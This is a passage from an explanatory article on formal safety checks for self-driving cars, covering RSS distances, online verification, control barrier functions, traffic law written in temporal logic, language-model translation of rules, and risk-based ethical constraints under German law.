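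The distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. With b_min = 4 m/s² and ρ = 0.5 s, lowering b_max to 6 m/s² reduces the distance to 34.8 m, and raising it to 10 m/s² increases it to 48.2 m. If b_max is infinite, the car has to assume that any moving car ahead could stop instantly, and keep 68.2 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because the values define what drivers may assume about each other.

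*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety model based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The model uses a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², front-car braking of 7 m/s² and a standstill gap of 2 m. With both cars at 20 m/s, its risk score is zero at gaps of 40.4 m or more. The score rises gradually to one as the gap shrinks below that, whereas RSS has a single threshold between safe and dangerous.

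IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), addresses part of the problem. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users that the developer of a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake. The standard's test for these assumptions is whether the behavior is "reasonably foreseeable". In IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the working group asks whether a driver passing a pedestrian should allow for the pedestrian suddenly jumping into the road, or only for what experience suggests is foreseeable.

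The standard does not set the values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to choose and validate them. The standard also concerns the behaviour of other road users, while ρ and b_min, the two values that vary in the table, describe the car itself. On the working group's page, IEEE says that perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

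An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user, but leaves these limits in place. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and the formal edition was due that summer. The group's eight voting members at the time included Aurora, Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, and regulators attended only as occasional observers. The companies that build the cars thus agree on which assumptions to consider, but each still chooses its own values for them.

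### A fail-safe plan for every trajectory

*Online verification* computes, while the car is driving, where other road users could go and whether the car could still avoid them, whereas RSS reduces each encounter to a formula. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) describes one such method, which Pek developed with Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich.

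The method starts with *reachable sets*, which contain every position a road user could reach by a given time. Suppose a car ahead travels at 10 m/s, and the checker assumes it can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 6 and 11.5 m further along. After three seconds the range is 6.25 to 43.5 m, because the car may have braked to a stop or accelerated the whole time. The checker then removes movements that would break traffic law. A speed limit of 14 m/s, for instance, lowers the upper end to 39.3 m. Measurement errors make the sets larger.

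In each cycle, the checker takes the following steps:

1. It calculates the areas that other road users could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds.
2. It finds the last moment on the planned trajectory from which the car could still brake or swerve to safety. Pek calls the time until then the *time to react*.
3. From that moment, it looks for a *fail-safe plan* that avoids all of those areas and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing in a permitted place or following another car at a safe distance.
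4. If it finds a plan in time, it releases the trajectory up to that moment and stores the fail-safe plan. Otherwise, the car carries out the fail-safe plan that it stored in an earlier cycle.

The old plan is still valid in step 4 because it already allowed for everything the others could lawfully do. It is also available if the planner crashes or the computer misses its deadline. Like the method in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, this method depends on a safe starting state, such as being parked, and on predictions that cover what the others actually do.

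*The accident preventers* (2020), TUM's account of a study by Pek, Althoff and two colleagues, gives a prediction range of three to six seconds. Predicting further ahead is possible but of limited use, because the reachable sets soon cover most of the road and leave no space for a plan.

### What the tests of online verification found

Pek first tested the method in a BMW 7 Series on a closed track, in 127 runs over two days at speeds of up to 15 m/s. The obstacles were foam cars and pedestrians, along with simulated road users added to the car's model of its surroundings. In some runs, a deliberately bad planner produced random trajectories that ignored the obstacle. The car followed them until it had to react, then braked or swerved around the dummy. Pek reports that the fail-safe plans kept the car safe throughout, but the tests included no real traffic.

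For more complicated traffic, Pek used recordings of three scenes from the Munich area: a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in a dense queue, and a pedestrian who walks into the road while looking at a phone. In the first and third scenes, Pek also tried a planner that ignored all other road users. The car still completed the left turn safely, but it braked at up to 6 m/s² because the checker intervened more often. People in a recording cannot react to the simulated car, so these tests leave out how other drivers would respond to such braking.

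The method's legal rules forbid pedestrians to cross in front of passing vehicles, so the reachable set of a law-abiding pedestrian stays off the road. The pedestrian scene also depended on Pek removing this restriction beforehand for the pedestrian with the phone. In a real car, the guarantee would depend on another component recognising that a person might step out.

A simulation showed how much a learned planner may come to rely on the checker. In ten motorway scenarios of about 500 seconds each, the planner caused no collisions when it could choose only verified actions. With the check switched off, it crashed in nine of the ten. The planner had trained with the check in place, so its training put little pressure on it to learn to avoid collisions itself.

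To measure false rejections, Pek analysed four drives by a human driver on a 17 km route and reported the one with the most interventions. For each moment, the software assessed what would happen if the driver's current steering and acceleration stayed the same for six seconds. Of 6,157 checks in 21 minutes, 101 failed, or 1.6%. Pek examined each failure by hand:

| Reason for the failure | Checks | Pek's judgement |
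|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | justified |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | false rejection |
| Optimisation program found no solution, for unknown reasons | 14 | false rejection |
| Another car left the mapped road to park | 7 | false rejection |

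More than half of the failures, 54 of 101, were false rejections. In the longest intervention, the car would have slowed from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds because another car had turned into a car park that was missing from the map. Better maps and a fuller set of traffic rules would remove most of these errors. Pek counts no missed hazards because, by definition, every situation that satisfies the method's own rules counts as safe. The drive therefore provides evidence about needless interventions but very little about missed ones.

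### Control barrier functions

RSS leaves the car free until it crosses a threshold. A *control barrier function* restricts the car gradually as it approaches the limit. The function *h*(*x*) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. In its simplest form, the rule is that the controller must choose an input *u* for which

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x).

The left side is the rate at which the margin *h* changes, which depends on *u*. The constant α sets how quickly the car may use up its margin. The rule lets *h* fall quickly when it is large and not at all when it is zero.

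For the van, with *D* as the gap and a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s², a suitable function is h = D − 3 − v²/12. If the car brakes at a rate *u*, then dh/dt = v·(u/6 − 1), and the rule becomes u ≥ 6·(1 − α·h/v). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the car doesn't have to brake at a gap of 36.75 m, where *h* is 15 m. At 26.75 m it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 21.75 m it needs the full 6 m/s². A checker can adjust the planner's command by only as much as the inequality requires, so the car usually keeps driving instead of stopping.

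Two barriers can conflict. Suppose a lorry follows the car at the same speed, 8.75 m behind, and can brake at 5 m/s². To leave the lorry room to stop, the designer adds a second barrier, h₂ = G − (w²/10 − v²/12), where *G* is the gap behind the car and *w* is the lorry's speed. Here h₂ is 5 m. Until the lorry brakes, dh₂/dt = −2.5·u, so the car may brake at no more than 2 m/s². If the van is 26.75 m ahead, the first barrier requires at least 4 m/s². No braking value in the car's range of 0 to 6 m/s² satisfies both barriers. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car could not satisfy the first barrier even without the lorry.

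The designer therefore has to show that, in every state that satisfies both barriers, the car's brakes and tyres can deliver an input that respects both. If no such proof exists, the designer has to decide in advance which barrier to relax. RSS avoids this particular contradiction by making the lorry driver responsible for the gap behind the car.

### When others break the rules

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other vehicles on all sides. If one of them swerves into it, the car may have nowhere to go, and it could rule this out only by staying off the road. They also show that no collisions would occur if every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, but self-driving cars will share the road with people who make mistakes.

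A passenger may reasonably object that being blameless is little comfort in a crash. Suppose the car in front hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, braking harder than any b_max allows for. A car 43.2 m behind that does only the minimum the proper response requires, accelerating for half a second and then braking at 4 m/s², hits it at 14.1 m/s. If it instead holds its speed of 20 m/s for that half second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 35 m and avoids the collision.

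Under RSS's duty to avoid accidents, the car must take an evasive manoeuvre when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without violating its duties to anyone else. To find such a manoeuvre, it assumes that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration, either until it stops if it is slowing down or indefinitely if it is speeding up. This is less cautious than the worst case assumed in the distance formula, so the manoeuvre can fail if the other driver does something different.

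Other drivers can also put the car in violation of the rule. If someone cuts in 20 m ahead at 20 m/s, the car is 23.2 m short of the required distance. A checker that rejects every trajectory with a violation would reject them all. The proper response is for the car to brake at 4 m/s² after the response time. If the other car keeps its speed, about one second of braking slows the car to 16 m/s and widens the gap to 22 m, which is enough at the lower speed. The checker should therefore accept trajectories that restore the safe distance in the prescribed way, even though they begin with a violation.

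The proofs of RSS and of Pek's method both assume that the car starts in a safe state. If another road user makes an illegal manoeuvre, neither proof guarantees that the car has a safe way out. The car can still search for one, and if every option is bad, it can use a violation score to help it choose.

### Is the distance too cautious?

Critics of RSS object that it assumes worst-case behavior from everyone at once. Ruan and colleagues call its distances intentionally conservative and compare them with a physical limit, the distance needed if both cars brake as hard as they can and the rear car reacts instantly. If both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², the limit is 8.3 m, while RSS requires 23.9 m for a response time of 0.5 s. Between these distances, the rear car could in principle still avoid a collision, but it might not be able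 to react fast enough.

Much of the caution comes from one assumption, that the car may be accelerating at full rate when the car in front brakes. *eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) describes a modified version, RSS_X, that replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's recent acceleration and adds a standstill gap. For a car at a steady 20 m/s, this reduces the required distance from 43.2 m to 35 m plus the standstill gap. The shorter distance is justified only if the checker also prevents the car from accelerating during its response time. Other researchers have chosen parameters from recordings of motorway traffic, which brings the distances closer to those people keep but may also copy their bad habits.

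The two-second rule, which Pek gives as the approximate legal minimum in Germany, means a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s. By that standard, 43.2 m is ordinary and 23.9 m is short. In Pek's test drive, the human driver was too close to the car in front in only 26 of 6,157 checks, so keeping a safe distance did not seem to conflict with normal driving on that route. Merging into a dense queue is harder because there may be no gap of the required length.

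Lin and colleagues extend RSS to merging, with separate conditions for the cars ahead of and behind the gap. The merging car must have the RSS distance to the car behind even if that car accelerates as hard as possible during the first half of the lane change. After that, the car behind has a duty to brake. If no gap is long enough, the merging car has to stop before its lane ends. The extended rules cut merging time by 73.5% in simulation, but in traffic the result would depend on whether human drivers accept the duty to brake.

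### Designing the fallback

Braking to a stop is the usual fallback because it is simple and ends in a state the car can maintain, but it is not always the safest. A car that stops in a junction blocks crossing traffic, and one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. For the left turn in Munich, Pek allowed fail-safe plans to end only before or after the junction, so the car could enter only once the checker had confirmed that it could leave.

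At high speed, swerving can also work when it is too late to stop by braking. Moving 3.5 m sideways at no more than 4 m/s² takes about 1.9 seconds at any speed, so the distance travelled during a swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 15 m/s, the car covers 28 m while swerving but needs only 18.75 m to stop at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, it covers 56 m while swerving but needs 75 m to stop. However, swerving requires free space beside the car and uses some of the tyre grip needed for braking.

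In one of Pek's simulations, a slower car cuts in 15 m ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s and brakes hard. The self-driving car has 0.15 seconds left to react and avoids a collision by swerving into the left lane. When Pek blocked that lane with an obstacle, the car could avoid a collision only by using the hard shoulder. Pek recommends allowing cars to do this in such emergencies, which would require a change in the law. A checker that treats the edge of the lane as a hard constraint would reject the only safe trajectory in this case.

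The right fallback also depends on what has just happened. Pulling over is often better than stopping in a lane, but in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi pulling over after a crash dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. A fallback that is safe in normal traffic needs a separate check before the car uses it after a collision or sensor failure.

The fallback must also be ready when it is needed. Sending some of a car's planning to a computer outside the vehicle saves energy but lengthens the response time. For cars that do this, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adds a *guarded* state between safe and dangerous. Suppose the response time is 1 s with the remote computer and 0.5 s with the car's own, and switching takes 0.1 s. With the other values from the first RSS example, the car needs 62.6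 m to rely on the remote computer, but only 46.9 m if it can switch back in time. Between these distances the situation is guarded, and the car prepares its own planner and the braking response. Below 46.9 m it switches back and brakes.

Dehler and colleagues tested the design in simulation, where it was safer than earlier ways of using remote computers, and ran it in a real test car. However, the car can use the remote computer less often. The calculation also depends on the switching time, so 46.9 m is too short if the car's own planner takes longer than expected to start.

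All of these fallbacks act only after a problem appears. Zheng and colleagues call this *reactive* safety and contrast it with *proactive* planning, in which the planner prepares for several possible developments at once. If a car in the next lane might cut in, the planner calculates one trajectory for a cut-in and one for no cut-in, both starting the same way. The car follows the shared part until the other driver's intention is clear, then takes one of the branches. It might slow slightly to keep both options open, whereas a reactive design would hold its speed and brake hard after the cut-in.

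Branching plans reduce the need for emergency manoeuvres, but they cover only the developments that the planner has included. Zheng and colleagues find that designers mostly use reactive fallbacks for faults inside the car and increasingly use branching plans for uncertain behaviour by other road users. They recommend combining the two, so that a branching planner keeps options open and a reactive check can still stop the car if none of the expected cases occurs.

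## Turning traffic law into tests a computer can run

The law on stopped school buses, which collision tests cannot enforce, shows how a statute becomes a test. US state laws differ in their details, but in simplified form, a driver who has stopped for a school bus must stay stopped while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. A later section describes incidents in which Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses.

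Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turn German motorway law into formulas in four steps. First they collect the legal text and the court decisions that interpret it. Then they restate each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers can review. Next they define the facts the computer has to test, and finally they combine them in a formula.

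For the school bus, the car has to establish these facts:

- **Whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus, and has stopped.**
- **Whether its red lights are flashing.** A flashing lamp is dark part of the time, so the software has to compare several images. Judging from one image, it could conclude between two flashes that the car may go.
- **Whether the stop arm is out.** Another vehicle may hide it.
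- **Whether the law applies on this side of the road.** States differ on whether oncoming drivers must stop when a central reservation separates them from the bus, so the car needs to know the road layout and which state it is in.
- **Whether the car itself is standing still.** Measured speed is rarely exactly zero, so the designer has to pick a tolerance, such as 0.1 m/s.

### The rule in temporal logic

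Ordinary logic can combine these facts with ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and ⟹ (if … then). But the rule also depends on the order of events, which *temporal logic* expresses with extra operators. *Metric* temporal logic adds time limits. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use five such operators:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(p) | p holds now and at every later moment |
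| F[0,3](p) | p holds at some moment within the next three seconds |
| X(p) | p holds at the next time step |
| O(p) | p holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| p S q | q held at some moment, and p has held ever since |

Let *signal* mean that a stopped school bus is ahead and its lights are flashing or its arm is out: bus ∧ (lights ∨ arm). Let *stopped* mean that the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s. The rule is then

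G( (signal S (signal ∧ stopped)) ⟹ stopped ).

The part with S is true if the car stood still at some moment while the signal was on, and the signal has stayed on since. If so, the car must still be stopped. G applies this test at every moment. Once the lights go out and the arm folds in, the condition is false and the car may leave.

This formula needs a second rule that makes the car stop in the first place. If the lights start to flash when the car is already beside the bus, no trajectory can satisfy a rule to stop behind it. The intersection formulas handle the same problem at yellow lights by requiring a car to stop only if, when the light changed, it could have done so without braking harder than 4 m/s². A school-bus rule could include the same condition.

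The stop-sign rule uses most of the other operators. In simplified form, it is

G( (passing line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) ⟹ O(G[0,3](line ahead ∧ stopped)) ).

Whenever the car passes the line, it must at some earlier point have stood in front of the line for three seconds. "Passing" means the line is ahead of the car now but not at the next time step, which requires the operator X.

About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions satisfied this formula. That figure overstates how well drivers obeyed the stop-sign rule, because an if–then rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, and most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign. Many of those that did rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

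### From a verdict to a violation score

*Signal temporal logic* uses inequalities about measured quantities, such as v ≤ 0.1, and gives each formula a number called its *robustness*, ρ. A positive ρ is the margin by which a trajectory complies, and a negative ρ is the size of the breach. The violation score is therefore max(0, −ρ). The computer builds up ρ from the parts of the formula:

- For x ≤ c, ρ is c − x.
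- For ¬p, it is −ρ(p).
- For p ∧ q, it is the smaller of the two values, and for p ∨ q the larger.
- For G(p), it is the smallest value over the period, and for F(p) the largest.

Suppose the car is waiting behind the bus, and the checker predicts that the lights will flash for the whole five seconds of each trajectory. The rule then reduces to G(v ≤ 0.1), and ρ is 0.1 minus the trajectory's highest speed.

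| Trajectory | Highest speed | Robustness | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay stopped | 0 m/s | 0.1 | 0 |
| Creep forward | 0.5 m/s | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drive past the bus | 8 m/s | −7.9 | 7.9 |

The score depends only on the worst moment, so creeping for one second scores the same as creeping for five. Taking the smaller of two scores may also mean comparing metres with metres per second, which makes sense only if the designer has scaled them first.

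A small error in such a formula can reverse its effect. Hajieghrary and colleagues write the red-light rule as w·(v − v_stop) ≤ 0, where v is the car's speed and v_stop is the speed that counts as stopped. The weight w is max(0, 1 − d/R), where d is the distance to the stopping point and R is the distance at which the rule takes effect. Without the max, w would be negative at distances greater than R, and the planner would be rewarded for accelerating towards the light.

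### Putting numbers on open terms

Traffic laws contain terms that no sensor can measure. Prakken finds in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* that most Dutch traffic rules are concrete, but some are open to interpretation. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close for stopping to be "reasonably possible". A general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic applies even to a driver who obeys every specific rule. California has a similar rule against driving too slowly, and police there stopped a Google car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it.

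To test such terms, Maierhofer and both sets of co-authors chose numbers:

| Legal idea | Test |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly on an empty road | Braking harder than 2 m/s² |
| Being in congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Passing slow traffic on the right at "slightly higher" speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Endangering another vehicle at a junction | Occupying the shared area less than 1 s before it arrives, entering within 0.5 s of it being there, or making it brake at 1 m/s² or more |

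A self-driving car that satisfied all the motorway formulas would drive differently from most of the people around it. Of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. Even a momentary breach counted as a violation. The distance rule was not especially strict. With Maierhofer and colleagues' values, a car following another needs a gap of only about 11 m when both are travelling at 30 m/s, though it needs more if it is closing in on a slower car.

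Prakken points out that engineers can comply with an open term without settling its full meaning, as long as their policy stays within it. If courts might accept any following gap above 1.5 seconds as reasonable, a car that keeps two seconds complies, even if the exact limit is unsettled. But a car that is too cautious can break the ban on impeding traffic, as the Google car did.

Another project, with a carmaker and a law firm, formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving. According to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), the team wrote two versions of each rule because of vague terms, one to reliably detect compliance and the other to reliably detect violation. In the example above, the first version might require two seconds and the second might report a breach below one second. Between those values, the computer would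 return no result. A checker could use the first version to plan and the second to identify plainly illegal trajectories.

### Exceptions, intentions and local custom

Exceptions can have exceptions. Dutch law requires drivers to keep right, except in a motorway traffic jam, where they must keep right only if an authorised official tells them to. An engineer can store these as separate rules with an order of priority, which a later section covers, or write the exceptions into each rule, which Prakken prefers when engineers need to link a specific behaviour to a specific rule. If a police officer may wave traffic past the school bus, the condition in the formula gains "∧ ¬waved past". The car must then also distinguish an officer from a pedestrian, and a signal to go from a signal to stop.

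No list of exceptions to traffic law is complete. For example, Dutch law may excuse a driver who carefully passes a red light to get a wounded person to hospital, under a general principle about protecting legitimate interests. Prakken concludes that rule-based logic can be used to apply the exceptions engineers have listed, but not to work out when a new one is needed.

Some rules depend on what other people are about to do. For example, whether a car must give way at an intersection can depend on whether the other vehicle will turn. Researchers working from a recording can look up where that vehicle went, but a car on the road has to predict it, so a correct formula can return the wrong verdict when the prediction is wrong. The intersection rules also assume a clear view and leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police signals.

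The same manoeuvre can be legal in one country and illegal in another. Chinese law lets drivers turn right at a red light if they don't hinder anyone. In Germany they may do so only where a green-arrow sign permits it, and only after stopping.

Drivers also follow customs that differ from the written rules. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, in which 88% agreed that the road has unwritten rules. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, yet many flash them to let someone else go first. A self-driving car that ignores this custom may wait for a driver who is waiting for it, but if it relies on the custom, it may pull out in front of someone who meant "get out of the way".

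Prakken therefore describes good driving as "rule-guided" rather than rule-governed. The law is one of several influences on how people drive, and they accept some illegal acts, such as crossing a line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. A checker that treats every traffic law as a hard constraint would leave the car stuck behind that vehicle.

### Repairing a trajectory with REDriver

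So far, the checker has only judged trajectories. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, describe software that also changes them. It sits between the planner and the controls of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and aims for the largest gain in robustness per unit of change to the plan:

1. It combines the planned trajectory with the predicted surroundings and calculates ρ for the traffic laws.
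2. If ρ is at or below a threshold θ, it finds the earliest moment at which this happens.
3. It calculates how strongly each quantity at that moment, such as speed or distance to the stop line, affects ρ. Because "smallest" and "largest" change abruptly, it uses smooth approximations of them.
4. It changes the most influential quantity that the car controls, usually just one. If ρ falls, it halves the change and tries again.

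In one example, a car approaches a light that is about to turn red. With θ set to 10, the margin first falls too low six seconds ahead, when it drops to 6.15. REDriver moves the car's planned position for that moment back by 7.7 m, which raises the margin to 13.85.

But it leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The car would have to average 1.7 m/s for the two seconds before that point and 8.3 m/s for the two seconds after it, and would still end up past the stop line. The controls cannot follow such a plan exactly. Sun and colleagues treat the planner as a black box and don't model how position and speed depend on each other. They rely on the planner producing a new trajectory soon afterwards, which REDriver can repair again. They prove that each repair raises ρ, but not that the result is legal or physically possible.

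The team tested REDriver in simulated scenarios where Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic law, running each 100 times. REDriver raised the pass rate above 50% for seven of 14 provisions. The simulator lacked features needed for the other seven, such as working fog lights. At the best threshold for each group of laws, the pass rate rose by 30 to 56 percentage points.

The table shows how many of 100 runs obeyed the traffic-light law at three junctions:

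| Junction | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | Best θ | θ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction, heavy traffic | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo's main fault was hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it go. At the T-junction, Apollo often issued a stop command to avoid a crash, and REDriver could not override that command. The repairs were under 1 m on average, and the check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and 12 milliseconds at most. These results assume accurate sensor data.

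REDriver performs much worse at θ = 1.0. At the single-direction junction, it altered 42.6% of plans, up from 3.6% at θ = 0.9. Sun and colleagues explain that many valid trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1. This is probably because the software stores a green light as 1 and a red light as 2, and so treats the difference between the two codes as a safety margin.

Translating the red-light law into a formula also changed its meaning by turning a permission into a duty. Chinese law allows drivers turning right to pass a red light if they don't hinder others. The formula requires a car near the line to exceed 0.5 m/s within two seconds if there is no priority traffic within 20 m. If a pedestrian has priority, neither half of the formula restricts the turning car, so another rule has to protect the pedestrian.

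### Translation by language models

Translating laws by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) took 20 rules about solid white lines from German court decisions and asked GPT-4.1 to translate them into Prolog, a logic programming language. People then judged whether each program ran and matched the rule's meaning.

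| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Rule first rewritten in simplified English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Original wording, no examples, four guided steps | 15 of 20 | 25% |

In the four-step method, the model identifies who must do what, describes the scene, writes the logic and explains it. The sample is small, and the best method beat the next by only three rules. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of what the newest models can do. An earlier system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic and was correct 72.91% of the time, according to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

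The kinds of mistakes matter as much as the rates. One method turned "straight ahead or left" into "straight ahead and left". All three missed that a narrow lane was the reason for a ban on overtaking. The model tended to replace terms like "reasonable distance" with an invented label, such as "safe distance", that had no number a car could test. Rules like "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent bans, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. The school-bus rule has the same structure, so a car with that mistake might stop for a bus and never start moving again.

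Such errors are hard to spot because the output can still be a valid formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), which is about instructions to machines, not law, therefore defines a translator's accuracy as the probability that its formula is equivalent to the one the user intended. At an error rate of 25%, about 28 of the 111 German motorway rules would be mistranslated. A model can save drafting time, but lawyers and engineers would still have to review every rule and test it on example scenes.

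### The dispute over a digital highway code

In 2019, researchers and a self-driving car company jointly called for a "Digital Highway Code", a public, complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions. It would set rules for what drivers now improvise, such as when to cross the centre line around an obstruction or how to pass a broken traffic light. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) adds that engineers could use such a code to find conflicts between rules and to determine whether a car broke a rule and why.

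Supporters also expect formal traffic rules to clarify who is to blame for a crash. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that if a car is proved to always obey the formal rules, it cannot be held responsible for a collision. But under Dutch law, as Prakken describes it, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuring a pedestrian or cyclist even without breaking a traffic rule, unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, an event beyond the driver's control. Courts seldom accept that defence, and almost never when the victim is under 14. A formal code could show that a car obeyed the rules, but legislators would have to decide whether that frees the owner from liability.

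Tennant and colleagues object that turning road rules into code would change them. British road rules include legal duties, official advice and social habits, and people use judgement to reconcile them. Code could erase the distinctions between these, make flexible rules rigid and impose the same rules on very different places. It could also shift burdens onto other road users. For example, some promoters of self-driving cars have suggested that pedestrians carry electronic tags so that sensors can detect them. In the twentieth century, motoring groups lobbied for rules that pushed pedestrians off the roads, and Tennant and colleagues want a democratic debate before something similar happens.

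Turning flexible traffic laws into rigid rules can sometimes improve safety. According to one estimate, technology that eliminated nearly all speeding could halve fatal accidents in the UK. The case for flexibility is stronger where a rigid rule would block an ambulance or leave a car stuck behind a broken-down van.

Even if the law stays vague, a car's software needs exact numbers. Without a public code, each manufacturer decides privately whether "abruptly" means 2 m/s² or 3. A published code would let outsiders see and challenge the numbers. If it used two versions of each rule, as the German motorway project did, courts could still decide the cases in between.

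## Writing ethical constraints as limits on risk

Trajectories that pass every physical and legal test can still divide risk between people differently. An ethical constraint limits which of these trajectories the car may follow, and it can take three forms.

The first ethical rule bars the car from using facts such as a person's age or sex to decide whom to endanger. The second caps the risk that a trajectory may impose on any one person. The checker can treat this cap as a hard constraint and use the excess above it as the violation score. The third is a principle for distributing the risk that remains below the cap. It ranks the admissible trajectories and usually works as a soft cost.

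### Probability times harm

The cap and the distribution principle both need a number for each person's risk. The usual definition is R = p·H, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do to that person, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst harm).

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich, describes how a car can calculate both. A neural network predicts a most likely path for each road user, with a spread of alternatives around it. The software compares this spread with the car's planned positions to find *p* at each moment. For the harm to person A in a collision with B, it first estimates how much A's speed would change:

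Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. It then converts this into harm:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)).

The constants c₀ and c₁ and the value c_area, which depends on where the impact occurs, come from US crash records. They differ between people inside vehicles and unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The scale for *H* is based on the probability of a serious injury.

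Suppose a 1,500 kg car moving at 10 m/s hits a cyclist moving in the same direction at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by only 0.3 m/s, so the collision has very different consequences for the cyclist and the person in the car.

A trajectory lasts several seconds, and the algorithm takes the highest value of p·H at any moment as the person's risk. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same collision repeatedly. But the highest value can understate the risk, because a car that drives beside a cyclist for four seconds has more chances to hit them than one that passes in half a second.

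### One choice, two answers

In the first section's example, a car passes between a parked van and a cyclist. Suppose trajectory 1 takes the car towards the cyclist and away from the van's doors, while trajectory 2 keeps it closer to the van. The risks below are far higher than a real car should accept, to keep the arithmetic easy to read.

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the passenger | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
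| Risk to the cyclist | 0.0040 | 0.0025 |
| Total risk | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Difference between the two people | 0.0030 | 0.0005 |

A car that minimises total risk picks trajectory 1, while one that protects whoever is worst off picks trajectory 2, because its highest individual risk is lower. With a cap of 0.0035 on individual risk, the car rejects trajectory 1, which has a violation score of 0.0005, before ranking the options. If the cap were 0.0045, both trajectories would pass and the car would use its distribution principle to choose between them. If it were 0.0025, neither would pass, because trajectory 2 puts the passenger at a risk of 0.0030.

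### What German law requires

In 2021, Germany added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act, with technical requirements for cars that drive without a human driver in approved areas. The official wording is in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill. According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, it became law almost unchanged. Under paragraph 2, number 2, the car needs an accident-avoidance system that

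- is designed to avoid and reduce damage,
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another, with the protection of human life as the highest priority, and
- does not weigh people further by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The second point ranks human life above property and animals. The third is a ban on information. It uses the German word *Gefährdung* (endangerment), so the ban covers risks to life as well as deaths that are certain. None of the three points caps risk or gives a principle for distributing it between people.

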